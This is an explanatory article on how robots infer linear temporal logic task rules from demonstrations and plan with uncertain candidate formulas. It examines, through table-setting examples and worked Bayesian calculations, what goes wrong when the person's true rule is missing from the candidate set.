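# Acting when a person's temporal rule is not among the formulas a robot considers

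## What does a robot plan from when it is unsure which rule the person has in mind?

Learning from demonstration is a way of programming a robot by showing it a task instead of writing instructions. For example, a person sets a dinner table three times, sensors record where and when each item was placed, and software infers which ways of setting the table the person would accept. The recordings are rarely enough to determine this. If the plate went down before the bowl every time, the recordings are consistent both with a rule about the order (the bowl stands on the plate, say) and with the person just happening to reach for the plate first.

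More demonstrations don't always help a robot find the right rule. In *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018) collected 71 demonstrations of table setting. Under one version of their method, the most probable rule after all 71 included a requirement to place the fork before the spoon. The task had no such requirement, but people had happened to place the fork first in all but four of the demonstrations.

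Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, proposed that the robot should plan with a list of candidate rules, each assigned a probability, and keep considering several of them while it works. The hard case is when the person's actual rule is missing from the list.

### Rules as formulas over traces

A robot's raw data are positions and angles, so it needs a labelling function to check a rule such as "plate before bowl". This function turns the state of the world at each moment into the truth values of a few named facts, or propositions. In the dinner-table work, the proposition for the bowl is true when the bowl's tracked position is within a set tolerance of its proper place. Another proposition becomes false when either of the demonstrator's wrists comes too close to a centrepiece. The sequence of truth values over one execution of the task is called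 a trace, and the robot judges the execution from its trace alone.

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, is a formal language for rules about traces. It has the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨), and it adds operators for time. In the standard definitions, which Camacho, Bienvenu and McIlraith (2018), in *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures*, set out in full, the four that matter here work as follows:

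- X p ("next"): p holds at the following step.
- F p ("eventually"): p holds now or at some later step.
- G p ("always"): p holds now and at every later step.
- p U q ("until"): q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that one.

"Until" carries a promise that English "until" does not. The formula ¬Bowl U Plate rules out a bowl before the plate, and it also fails if the plate never arrives. (The PUnS paper prints a slightly different definition, in which q must come strictly later and p must still hold at that moment, but its worked example behaves in the standard way.)

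Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020), in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, give a small example with a fork, a bowl and a plate. It has two candidate rules:

- φ₁ = G ¬Fork ∧ F Bowl ∧ (¬Bowl U Plate)
- φ₂ = G ¬Fork ∧ F Bowl

φ₁ and φ₂ both forbid the fork and require the bowl, but only φ₁ requires the plate to come first. Suppose a trace has three steps, with nothing in place at step 1, the plate in place at step 2, and both the plate and bowl in place at step 3. G ¬Fork holds because the fork is absent throughout, and F Bowl holds because the bowl is in place at step 3. ¬Bowl U Plate also holds because the bowl is absent until the plate appears at step 2, so the trace satisfies both formulas. If the bowl instead arrives at step 2 and the plate at step 3, the first two clauses still hold, but the third fails because the bowl arrives before the plate. This swapped trace satisfies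 φ₂ but violates φ₁, so a person's verdict on it would distinguish the two candidates, unlike a verdict on the original trace, which satisfies both.

Every trace that satisfies φ₁ also satisfies φ₂, and the reverse does not hold. (The 2020 paper prints this implication the wrong way round in one sentence and correctly treats φ₁ as the stricter formula later on.)

### What a robot can know before the task is over

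Pnueli's logic is defined over infinite traces, but a task like setting a table is finite. One solution is to interpret the operators on finite traces, so that "always" means "at every step up to the last". Camacho and colleagues mainly use this version. PUnS instead sorts formulas by what can be established about them from a finite trace.

A formula is safe if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix, meaning a finite opening stretch after which every continuation violates the formula. G ¬Fork is safe because once the fork is on the table, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. A formula is co-safe if every trace that satisfies it has a good prefix, after which every continuation satisfies the formula. F Bowl is co-safe because once the bowl is in place, the formula is satisfied whatever happens later. *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (2017) states that a formula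 is safe if and only if its negation is co-safe.

The ordering clause, ¬Bowl U Plate, is co-safe but not safe. Once the plate arrives with no bowl before it, the clause is satisfied whatever happens next, which makes it co-safe. Safety would require every violation to be detectable in finite time. A bowl that arrives before the plate is detectable, but a trace in which neither object ever arrives also violates the clause, and at every step of that trace the plate could still arrive next.

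Deciding whether a formula is safe or co-safe takes a lot of computation in general, but a sufficient test needs only the operators. Once every "not" has been moved inward until it stands directly before a proposition, a formula is co-safe if it uses no temporal operators other than "next", "eventually" and "until", and safe if it uses none other than "next" and "always". PUnS admits formulas that join a safe part and a co-safe part with "and", as both φ₁ and φ₂ do. Formulas of this form belong to what logicians call the obligation class.

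To follow such a formula during a task, the robot rewrites it after each step into whatever must still hold from the next step on. This is progression. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) lists the rules compactly. Write prog(p) for the result of checking p against the current step:

- X p becomes p.
- F p becomes prog(p) ∨ F p.
- G p becomes prog(p) ∧ G p.
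- p U q becomes prog(q) ∨ (prog(p) ∧ (p U q)).

On the first trace above, the two candidates progress like this:

| Step | In place | What remains of φ₁ | What remains of φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | G ¬Fork ∧ F Bowl ∧ (¬Bowl U Plate) | G ¬Fork ∧ F Bowl |
| 2 | plate | G ¬Fork ∧ F Bowl | G ¬Fork ∧ F Bowl |
| 3 | plate, bowl | G ¬Fork | G ¬Fork |

After step 2, the two rules have identical remainders because the plate has satisfied the ordering clause, so the difference between the rules no longer affects what the robot might do next. If the bowl had come first, φ₁ would have progressed to "false" at that step, and a later plate could not have changed that.

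The table omits some simplification steps. At step 2, the rule for "until" yields "true ∨ (true ∧ (¬Bowl U Plate))", which simplifies to "true". *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) notes that "eventually" needs the same kind of simplification, and warns that repeated progression can make a formula grow exponentially. Simplifying after every step limits this growth in most practical uses, though pathological cases remain.

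### The formulas on the list

LTL permits endlessly many formulas, far too many to weigh one by one. Bayesian specification inference, the method that supplies PUnS with its candidates, considers only those that fit a fixed template. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, built the template from behaviours in a catalogue that Dwyer and colleagues published in 1999 for software verification. Every candidate is a conjunction of three parts:

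- An "always" part: G τ for each proposition τ in some chosen set, such as "the wrists are clear of the centrepiece".
- An "eventually" part: π → F ω for each chosen subtask, where ω is true once the subtask is complete and π is true if the occasion calls for it. A mug has to go on the table only if the meal needs one.
- An ordering part: π₁ → (¬ω₂ U ω₁) for each chosen pair, so that if the first subtask is due, the second must wait for it.

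The ordering pairs come from a graph without cycles, so no candidate can require both the plate before the bowl and the bowl before the plate. The graph also includes pairs implied by other pairs. In the dinner-table task, the large plate goes down before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl, so the large plate must also go down before the bowl, which makes three ordering clauses.

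The method takes the propositions, the labelling function and the conditions π as given. The robot has to infer which propositions must always hold, which subtasks must get done, and which pairs of subtasks have an order. With eight pieces of tableware and one centrepiece, the first two choices alone still allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations.

The output is a belief, a probability distribution over formulas. The method starts from a prior over every formula the template can generate, weights each one by how well it accounts for the demonstrations (with a bonus for stricter formulas among those that fit), and approximates the result with 10,000 random samples. For their planning experiment, Shah and colleagues used the belief inferred from 30 table-setting demonstrations, which assigned probability to 25 distinct formulas.

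### From a belief to a plan

A robot's planner usually works on a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from state to state, and a reward that depends only on the current state. Such a reward can't directly express a temporal rule, which depends on the order of events. A table with a plate and a bowl on it looks the same whichever was put down first, but one of the two orders violates φ₁.

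PUnS gets round this by adding the progressed formulas to the state, so that the robot carries along exactly as much history as the rules make relevant. In the fork, bowl and plate example, the belief gives φ₁ a probability of 0.3 and φ₂ a probability of 0.7. Progression turns φ₁ into a small machine with four states (the full formula, the formula without its ordering clause, G ¬Fork alone, and "false") and φ₂ into one with three. Pairing them gives twelve combinations. Most of these can never occur, because φ₁ cannot hold where φ₂ fails, and a search outward from the starting state finds only five:

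| What the robot has done | φ₁ | φ₂ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | open | open | 0 |
| placed the plate | open | open | 0 |
| placed the plate, then the bowl | satisfied | satisfied | 1.0 |
| placed the bowl first | violated | satisfied | 0.4 |
| placed the fork before the bowl | violated | violated | −1.0 |

When only a safe part of a formula remains, such as G ¬Fork, the formula counts as satisfied, because nothing has broken it if the task stops there. The rewards depend on which of PUnS's four decision criteria is used. The example uses the one that scores each formula +1 or −1 and weights the scores by probability, so placing the bowl first has a reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Shah and colleagues use ½(1 + r) to convert a reward r under this criterion into the probability, according to the belief, that the person would accept the trace. That probability is 0.7 for the bowl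 alone and 1 for plate then bowl.

The last step takes the product of this machine and a model of the physical task, in which actions may fail. Any standard planning or reinforcement-learning algorithm can then search for the behaviour with the highest expected reward. In this example, the robot places the plate, then the bowl, and leaves the fork alone. It places the plate even though it assigns 70% probability to a rule that does not mention the plate, because following the stricter rule satisfies both rules without reducing the reward.

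Beliefs for realistic tasks produce larger machines, and in the worst case the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of formulas. The 25 formulas from the dinner table compiled into 3,025 states, and including the 256 possible arrangements of eight pieces brought the full problem to 774,400 states. Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, could still handle a problem of that size, and the resulting policy ran on a physical robot arm.

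### When no formula on the list is right

The formula space is the set of formulas to which the robot can assign nonzero probability. Misspecification means that no formula in this space accepts exactly the traces that the person accepts. A formula can be written very differently from the person's rule and still be correct, as long as it accepts exactly the same traces.

Suppose the person in the three-object example wants the bowl to follow the plate at the very next step. Neither φ₁ nor φ₂ requires this, and the template cannot express it because it has no "next" operator. The robot places the plate, fumbles the bowl, and places it one step late. This trace satisfies both candidates, so the compiled machine gives the full reward of 1.0 and the probability of acceptance under the robot's belief is 1, but the person rejects the result.

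Ordinary uncertainty is a milder condition, in which the right formula is on the list but the robot has not singled it out. In the dinner-table belief, for example, the true formula was only the fourth most probable of the 25. Such uncertainty need not do any harm. When Shah and colleagues had people teach a robot to set a table by giving demonstrations and judging its attempts, the most probable formula at the end was the true one for 14 of 21 participants on the first task and 2 of 6 on the second. The robot still made no mistakes in any of the test runs.

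More evidence can resolve ordinary uncertainty about which formula is true, but not misspecification, where the true formula is not among those the robot considers. A simulated experiment in the 2019 inference paper by Shah and colleagues shows why. An agent had to visit five places, three of them in a fixed order and the other two at any time. With two of the paper's three priors, ten or more demonstrations were enough to bring the true formula into the top five candidates. The third prior generates only complete orderings of all five places, so it gives the true formula a probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies that zero by the likelihood of the demonstrations, so the probability stays at zero however many the agent sees. Shah and colleagues had written the true rule themselves, so they could foresee this and left that prior out of the comparison.

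Noisy demonstrations are a third case, in which the list contains the right formula but the person slips, such as by putting the bowl down too early in one recording out of ten. The inference method allows for slips by giving a small probability to demonstrations that break a candidate rule, set so that one violation cancels the support of four demonstrations that comply. A slip and a missing rule can look alike to the robot because in both cases a recording fails to fit. The difference is that the person would call the recording a mistake after a slip but would stand by it if the rule were missing.

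Work on reward functions, where the robot infers numerical preferences instead of formulas, made this distinction early. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm to make it keep its distance, when the robot cannot represent distance from the person. The robot then learns something from the push that the person never meant. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) makes the general point that a robot tracking its uncertainty considers which hypothesis is correct, but not whether any of them is. Neither paper tests temporal formulas, but the argument applies to any method with a fixed list of hypotheses, including PUnS.

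The standard method assumes that the true formula is listed. In PUnS, each listed formula has a probability of being the true specification, and these probabilities add up to 1, which leaves no probability that all of them are wrong. The usual tests make the same assumption. When Shah and colleagues evaluated their training method in simulation, they ran 200 trials at each of six settings and drew the true formula in every trial from the inference model's priors. Such results are evidence about how fast a robot can find a rule it can already represent.

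## How can a person's rule be missing from the formulas the robot considers?

A designer narrows the formula space by choosing the propositions, fixing a template, and perhaps limiting the length of formulas. LTL can't express every rule, and the planner may discard formulas it can't handle. A person's rule can be excluded at any of these points, and the remedy depends on which one.

### Facts that no proposition names

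Shah and colleagues gave the robot in their planning experiment eight propositions, one for each piece of tableware being in its correct position. Suppose a person doesn't want the robot to touch the rim of the glass. A run in which the gripper holds the rim and a run in which it holds the base produce the same trace, but the person accepts only the second. Any formula over these eight propositions is either true of both runs or false of both, so it is wrong about one of them. The robot needs a proposition such as RimTouched, not a richer grammar. The rule is then just G ¬RimTouched.

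A proposition can also be too coarse. The dinner-table labelling function counts a fork as in place anywhere within a tolerance, so if a person wants the forks exactly parallel, their rule depends on differences that the trace doesn't record. Changes during the task can be lost too. In the inference experiments, Shah and colleagues set the conditions π (such as whether the meal calls for a mug) before each demonstration and held them constant during it, but "If another guest turns up, set another place" depends on a condition that changes partway through.

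### Ordinary formulas that break the template

LTL can express many rules that the three-part template can't. For example, a person may want something to drink from and not mind whether it is a mug or a glass, which is F Mug ∨ F Glass. The template joins its clauses only with "and". It can require both, the mug, the glass, or nothing, and each option gives at least one wrong verdict:

| What the robot puts out | Person accepts? | F Mug ∧ F Glass | F Mug | F Glass | No clause |
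|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mug and glass | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| mug only | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| glass only | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| neither | no | no | no | no | yes |

A designer who foresaw this could define a single proposition that is true when either a mug or a glass is in place, and the rule would fit the template again.

Rules of the form "whenever p, later q" are harder to fit into the template. "Whenever something spills, wipe the table afterwards" is G(Spill → F Wiped). The closest clause in the template, π → F ω, checks π only at the start of the task. If the robot wipes the table at step 2 and spills something at step 4, F Wiped holds, but the robot breaks the person's rule unless it wipes the table again.

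The prior can also exclude rules that the template allows. Suppose the napkin must go down after both the fork and the knife, which can come in either order: (¬Napkin U Fork) ∧ (¬Napkin U Knife). This rule fits the template's ordering part, but the priors that Shah and colleagues used generate only complete orderings, sets of separate chains, or trees in which each item has at most one immediate predecessor. In all three, two items that both precede the napkin must also be ordered relative to each other, so the napkin rule has a prior probability of zero.

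### How common are such rules?

The catalogue that the template comes from also contains the spill rule's pattern, under the name "response". In *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (1999), Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources and matched 511 of them (92%) to one of eight patterns. Response was the most common, with 245 specifications, or 44% of the sample. The Property Specification Patterns project's *Survey of Property Specifications*, a web page about the same survey, gives the example of a lift that must arrive at a landing and open its doors after someone presses the button there.

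The same counts suggest that the template covers about a third of the sample, or 188 specifications. Its three parts correspond to the patterns for things that always hold, never happen, must happen, or must happen in a certain order, when the rule applies to the whole execution. The figure of 188 is probably an overestimate, because the catalogue's ordering pattern accepts executions in which neither event happens, whereas the template's "until" requires the earlier event to happen.

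Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019), in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, derived 22 patterns from 245 requirements in robotics papers. With these patterns they could express 370 (85%) of 436 requirements from two robot-programming toolkits. They counted 50 uses of "delayed reaction", their name for the response pattern.

They also examined 1,216 formal specifications from one of the toolkits and listed no delayed reactions among them. Of these specifications, 482 (40%) were "fast reactions", G(p → X q), which require q at the next step. The template lacks this pattern too. Both surveys suggest that rules about reacting to events are common, but the share that are response rules depends heavily on whose specifications one counts.

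The high coverage figures deserve some caution. Menghi and colleagues report that their catalogue covers 1,154 of 1,251 specifications, but only 424 of the 1,216 from the toolkit matched at first. Another 442 matched variants that they then added. One application also supplied 159 of the 436 requirements, including 47 of the 66 that the patterns could not express.

None of this measures what people want from a robot at home. Dwyer and colleagues, their collaborators and their students wrote 304 of the 555 specifications, and the rest came from published papers and other users of verification tools, in fields such as communication protocols and avionics. These people were writing rules for software to check, so they had reason to leave out anything the software couldn't express. The catalogue may also have shaped the group's specifications, since all 139 that they wrote after developing it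 matched a pattern.

A household user would probably state a rule in ordinary language, and it isn't always clear which formula a sentence stands for. When two robotics researchers independently translated requirements into patterns, they chose the same patterns and found no ambiguity for only 112 of the 370 requirements they could express this way.

### Rules longer than the limit

Methods that learn formulas often search only up to a certain size, because the number of candidates grows rapidly with length. Rules that count things reach such a limit quickly. Let Open be true at each step at which the robot opens the fridge. "Open the fridge at most twice" is then

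¬F(Open ∧ X F(Open ∧ X F Open)),

which rules out a third opening. This formula has five temporal operators, and allowing one more opening adds two. A learner with a limit of five can represent "at most twice" but has no room for "at most three times" in this form. The robotic catalogue includes patterns for "at most", "at least" and "exactly" n times, and all of them grow with n. Dwyer and colleagues give a similar rule for a lift, which may arrive at a floor at most twice between the call and the doors opening. Their formula nests five "until" operators.

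The nearest short formula is good enough for some rules but not others. If a person wants the fridge opened at most three times, a robot that opens it at most twice still follows the rule. But if the person wants the sauce stirred at least four times and the longest available formula requires three, the robot may stop too early.

A limit on formula size causes misspecification only if every equivalent formula in the grammar exceeds it. For example, the template uses 28 clauses to fix the order of eight pieces of tableware because it also writes out the implied pairs, but seven clauses, one for each neighbouring pair, would accept exactly the same traces. A limit of ten clauses would exclude only the longer formula.

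### Rules that no LTL formula expresses

Some rules have no LTL formula of any length. Wolper (1983), in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*, proved this for rules such as "check the pan at every second step", where the robot may check or not at the steps in between. A tempting attempt is

Check ∧ G(Check → X ¬Check) ∧ G(¬Check → X Check).

This forces the robot to alternate, so it rejects a robot that checks at every step, which the person would accept.

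No other formula works, because each is wrong about some trace in which the robot checks for i steps, misses one, and then checks at every later step. Wolper showed by induction that a formula with n "next" operators is either true of all such traces with i greater than n or false of all of them. But increasing i by one moves the missed check from a step where the person requires it to one where they don't, or the other way round. This changes whether the trace follows the person's rule but not whether it satisfies the formula, so the formula must be wrong about one of the two traces.

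A regular expression can state this rule as "a check, then anything" repeated. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, explain that LTL on finite traces has a similar gap and can't require a trace to have an even number of steps. They propose LDLf, which adds regular expressions to temporal formulas. Smith and Vardi (2021), in *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, note that checking whether a formula is satisfiable is in the same complexity class for LDLf as for LTL on finite traces. However, a robot learning from demonstrations would have more candidate formulas to tell apart with LDLf.

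A designer can work around this limit in practice. If the task has a maximum length, an LTL formula can list the relevant steps one by one, though it may then exceed a size bound. The designer could also add a proposition that is true at every second step, so that G(EvenStep → Check) expresses the rule.

Regular expressions cannot express unbounded counting either. The rule "Put out as many forks as plates, however many guests come" requires memory that can grow without limit. A household with twelve plates has only finitely many cases, so a formula exists, but it may be very long.

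Other rules concern what the robot could do. Suppose a person wants a robot vacuum cleaner always to be able to get back to its dock. Computation tree logic (CTL), which describes branching futures, expresses this as AG EF Dock, which means that at every point on every path, some continuation reaches the dock. The LTL formula G F Dock instead requires the robot to keep returning. Suppose the robot spends a whole run cleaning the bedroom, once with the door open and once with the door locked behind it. If no proposition describes the door, both runs give the same trace, but the person accepts only the first. De Giacomo and Vardi note, in discussing when actions are possible, that linear-time formulas describe runs that happen, not runs that could happen.

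Replacing LTL with a branching-time logic would add some rules but lose others, because each kind of logic can express properties that the other can't (Graf, 1984). A simpler remedy for the vacuum cleaner is to have the planner compute whether a route to the dock exists and make the result a proposition, RouteBack. The rule G RouteBack then fits even the three-part template.

Finally, a person may have a rule about how several executions compare, such as "lay the table the same way every evening". Forks on the left on Monday and on the right on Tuesday would break it, although either evening is fine on its own. An LTL formula is true or false of a single trace, so it can't express this comparison. Logicians call such rules hyperproperties. Treating the whole week as a single execution with one long trace makes some of them expressible in LTL.

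### Formulas that the planner drops

Even if a rule has a short LTL formula, the planner may be unable to use it. PUnS requires formulas that split into safe and co-safe parts, and the spill rule, G(Spill → F Wiped), does not. After each step, progression leaves either the original formula or the original formula with F Wiped attached. It never produces "true", "false" or a purely safe formula, which are the only outcomes that PUnS rewards or penalises. Adding response rules to the template would therefore not be enough, because the planner would also need a different way to judge a task when it ends. The same problem affects "leave the bread knife in the drawer or wash it", G ¬Knife ∨ F Washed, if the robot never touches the knife.

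Sampling can remove a formula too. For the dinner table, the prior that generates sets of chains allows 394,353 orderings of eight pieces. The other two parts of the formula add 512 choices for each ordering, which gives about 200 million formulas. With 10,000 samples, the inference method can draw at most about one formula in 20,000. The sampler favours formulas that fit the demonstrations well, and in this case it found the true one. But a formula that it never draws gets a probability of zero, as if the template had excluded it.

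The planner may then shorten the list again. Under the chance-constrained criterion, one of PUnS's four, the designer chooses a risk level δ and the planner keeps the most probable formulas until their total probability reaches 1 − δ. In the dinner-table experiment, Shah and colleagues kept four formulas with δ = 0.1 and three with δ = 0.3. The true formula ranked fourth, so the higher risk level excluded it. The robot arm still broke no constraint in 20 physical runs with the remaining three.

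### When a missing rule makes no difference

Two formulas that aren't equivalent can still give the same result on every trace the robot can produce. Suppose the person wants the bowl to be in place when the task ends. This can be written as F G Bowl, which means that from some step on, the bowl stays in place. The template can't nest operators like this, and its closest candidate is F Bowl. The two formulas give different results only on traces where the bowl is put in place and later removed. The robot in the dinner-table experiment chose which object to place next and had no action for taking one away. As long as nobody else moves the bowl, the robot can't produce such a trace, so planning with F Bowl does no harm.

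Demonstrations may not reveal the difference either. If the people who set the table also only put things down, both formulas fit every recording equally well.

A candidate formula that is stricter than the person's rule can also be harmless. A robot whose formula requires it to put out both a mug and a glass will satisfy a person who wanted either, if both are available. But if all the mugs are in the dishwasher, the robot may wait for one that the person doesn't need. Similarly, when an object was hidden from view, Shah and colleagues' robot placed everything else and then waited for the missing piece to reappear.

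The bowl rule stops being harmless once something other than the robot can move the bowl. If a child takes the bowl away halfway through the task, F G Bowl requires the robot to put it back, but F Bowl does not, because it became true when the bowl first arrived. A robot planning with F Bowl may therefore finish the task with the bowl missing.

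## What does the robot come to believe when every candidate formula is wrong?

A robot whose candidate formulas don't include the person's rule still forms a belief about that rule, and more demonstrations often make the robot more confident in that belief. It may settle on a formula that is too lax or too strict, and the person's habits can determine which.

### How one demonstration changes the belief

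The robot weights each formula by its likelihood, the probability of seeing the demonstrations if that formula were the person's rule. Computing the likelihood exactly would require a model of how people set tables, so Shah and colleagues use a substitute that depends only on how many clauses a formula joins with "and".

The N clauses of a formula can be true or false in 2ᴺ combinations, only one of which makes the whole formula true. If all the combinations were equally likely, a trace would satisfy the formula by chance with probability 1/2ᴺ. Each demonstration that satisfies the formula therefore multiplies its weight by 2ᴺ, and each added clause doubles this factor. In the earlier example, φ₁ has three clauses and φ₂ has two, so a demonstration that satisfies both multiplies the weight of φ₁ by 8 and the weight of φ₂ by 4.

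This bonus lets the robot learn strict rules from good examples alone. In a simulated task where an agent had to visit four places in a fixed order, Shah and colleagues compared a likelihood that includes the bonus with one that ignores the number of clauses. Without the bonus, the likelihood favoured short, uninformative formulas that every demonstration satisfied, while with it, the likelihood favoured longer formulas that captured more of the order.

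A formula that a demonstration violates gets a fixed weight ε instead, which is the method's four-to-one allowance for slips. (The expression for ε that Shah and colleagues published comes to about 103 for the dinner table, which can't be a probability, so the calculations below use the four-to-one ratio that they describe.)

The method can also learn from runs that the person rejects. If a formula with N clauses also rejects the run, it gains a factor of 2ᴺ/(2ᴺ − 1), which is 2 for one clause and 8/7 for three. If the formula accepts the run, it gets a factor of ε.

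### Twenty demonstrations of an unlisted rule

The following calculation uses a hypothetical example. A person places a plate, a fork and a bowl, and their only rule is that the bowl must not go down first, written ¬Bowl U (Plate ∨ Fork). Four of the six possible orders follow this rule.

The robot considers 19 candidate formulas, each a set of pairwise orderings of three objects, with no circular orderings and all implied pairs written out. They range from no constraint to a complete order with three clauses. None matches the person's rule, because the template can't join orderings with "or". For example, "plate before bowl" wrongly rejects the order fork, bowl, plate.

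All 19 candidates start with the same probability. A demonstration multiplies a candidate's weight by 2 for each ordering clause if it satisfies the candidate, and by 1/16 if it violates it. For a one-clause candidate, one violation then cancels exactly four demonstrations that comply. Suppose the person demonstrates each of the four acceptable orders once, and later has demonstrated each of them five times:

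| Candidate | Complies / violates (first 4) | Weight after 4 | Belief after 4 | Belief after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no ordering constraint | 4 / 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| plate before bowl | 3 / 1 | 2³ × 1/16 = 1/2 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| fork before bowl | 3 / 1 | 1/2 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| plate first | 2 / 2 | 4² × 1/16² = 1/16 | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| fork first | 2 / 2 | 1/16 | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
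| bowl last | 2 / 2 | 1/16 | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| the other 13 together | | 0.04 | 0.02 | below 0.001 |

After 20 demonstrations, the robot is 94% sure that the person doesn't care about the order. The probability it assigns to bowl, plate, fork being an acceptable order is the sum of its probabilities for the candidate formulas that accept that order. This sum rises from 0.37 before any demonstration to 0.46 after four and 0.94 after 20, even though the person never puts the bowl first.

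This happens because every stricter candidate that forbids a bowl-first run also forbids something the person does regularly. "No ordering constraint" is the only candidate that no demonstration violates, and it keeps its weight of 1 whichever orders appear. The calculation does not account for the absence of bowl-first orders, although a person choosing at random among all six orders would avoid them 20 times in a row only about once in 3,300 attempts. A separate test for misfit could use that fact.

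If the designer had added the person's rule as a twentieth candidate, its weight would be 2⁴ = 16 after the first four demonstrations, because the rule has one clause and every demonstration satisfies it. Its probability would be 0.88 at that point and above 0.999 after 20 demonstrations.

### Why a bad fit can look like a good belief

The last step of Bayes' rule divides each weight by the sum of the weights, so the resulting probabilities add up to one however small that sum was. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, make the same point about statistical models in general: if the prior puts all its probability on a model that excludes the truth, the posterior does too.

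Suppose the designer in the example allows only the six complete orders, as one of the three priors in the inference paper does. After the first four demonstrations, each of the four orders the person used fits one demonstration and contradicts three, so its weight is 8 × 1/16³ = 1/512. Dividing by the total weight raises each to a probability of about 0.25. A robot with four good candidates and no way to choose between them would have the same belief, but here each candidate contradicts three quarters of the demonstrations.

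If the designer allowed for no slips by setting ε to zero, the same four demonstrations would rule out all six orders. Every weight would then be zero, and Bayes' rule would give 0/0. Kleijn and van der Vaart define 0/0 as 0, which leaves every candidate with zero probability. A positive ε prevents this, but the robot then gets a belief that looks ordinary instead of an obvious error.

In principle, the full three-part template can't produce an empty belief, because it includes a formula with no clauses, which every trace satisfies. The drawback of including this formula is the lax belief in the table above.

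### The candidate closest to the data

Statisticians have studied what happens to a belief in the long run when the true hypothesis is missing. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the belief ends up on a limited set of candidates. These are the candidates with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the distribution that produces the data. For a true distribution P and a candidate's distribution Q, the divergence is

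D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over every demonstration x that can occur. It is zero when the two distributions match, and it is large when Q gives a low probability to something that happens often.

In the example, the person uses four of the six orders, each a quarter of the time. If "no ordering constraint" assigns equal probability to all six, its divergence is log₂(¼ ÷ ⅙) = log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58 bits per demonstration. A candidate that assigns zero probability to any order the person uses has infinite divergence.

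Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give a short argument for why the smallest divergence matters. With two candidates, it goes as follows:

1. Each demonstration x multiplies the odds of candidate 1 over candidate 2 by Q₁(x)/Q₂(x).
2. Over many demonstrations, the average of log₂(Q₁(x)/Q₂(x)) approaches its expected value, by the law of large numbers.
3. That expected value is D₂ − D₁, because the terms in P(x) cancel.
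4. After t demonstrations, the odds are therefore close to the prior odds times 2 to the power t(D₂ − D₁).

The odds of the candidate with the smaller divergence against the other grow exponentially, whatever its prior probability, as long as that isn't zero. The growth rate depends only on the difference between the two divergences, so the robot becomes confident in a poor candidate at 3 bits over a worse one at 4 bits as fast as it would in a perfect candidate at 0 bits over one at 1 bit.

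The clause-counting weights aren't exact probabilities, because their sum over all possible traces differs between formulas. The argument still works with the average logarithm of the weight. Each round of four demonstrations multiplies the weight of "plate before bowl" by 2³ and divides it by 2⁴, so the weight halves each round and is 1/32 after five rounds, as the table shows.

Berk also showed that several candidates can remain in the final set and that the belief need not settle among them. This happens in the example if "no ordering constraint" is removed, because "plate before bowl" and "fork before bowl" are then equally close to the data. Each demonstration of plate, bowl, fork multiplies the odds of "plate before bowl" over "fork before bowl" by 32, and each demonstration of fork, bowl, plate divides them by 32. If the person picks among the four acceptable orders at random, a surplus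 of one demonstration of either kind gives one of the two formulas a probability of about 0.97, and the surplus keeps changing sign. The robot therefore keeps switching from near-certainty in one wrong rule to near-certainty in the other, however long it watches.

The closest candidate can also be good enough. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a method for fitting curves can find the right curve even if it wrongly assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution. That mistake doesn't matter to a user who only wants the curve. F Bowl was also good enough in the earlier example where nothing could remove the bowl.

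### How habits become rules

The robot's belief moves towards the formula closest to the demonstrations, which need not be the one closest to the person's rule. Suppose the person in the example has the same rule but usually leaves the bowl until last. Of 20 demonstrations, nine go plate-fork-bowl, nine go fork-plate-bowl, one goes plate-bowl-fork and one goes fork-bowl-plate.

"Bowl last" has two clauses, so its weight is multiplied by 4 for each of the 18 demonstrations that comply and divided by 16 for each of the two that don't. The result is 2³⁶/2⁸ = 2²⁸, against 2¹⁵ for "plate before bowl" and 1 for no constraint. The robot is now more than 99.9% sure of a rule that forbids two orders the person has shown it. When the person followed the same rule but used the four orders equally often, the same number of demonstrations led to a belief that was too lax.

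With these weights, a one-clause constraint gains support whenever more than four fifths of the demonstrations comply with it. The needless rule that the fork goes before the spoon passes that threshold, since 67 of the 71 table-setting demonstrations complied. If each of the four exceptions cancels four compliant demonstrations, 51 doublings remain in favour of the clause.

That result came from the prior that generates trees of subtasks, which favours long chains. With the prior that generates separate chains, the true formula was among the five most probable for every number of demonstrations Shah and colleagues tried. Both priors could generate the true formula, so the fork-and-spoon rule shows that the robot can mistake a habit for a rule, but not that a missing formula caused the mistake. Shah and colleagues point out that extra orderings restrict the robot but do not make it act incorrectly.

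Their study of air-combat exercises is closer to a case where the true rule could be missing from the candidates, because nobody had written the rules down as formulas. They simulated 24 missions with 18 friendly aircraft each, and an expert acting as mission commander judged whether each mission met three objectives. A program, in the role of the robot, had to infer a formula for each objective from the missions and the verdicts.

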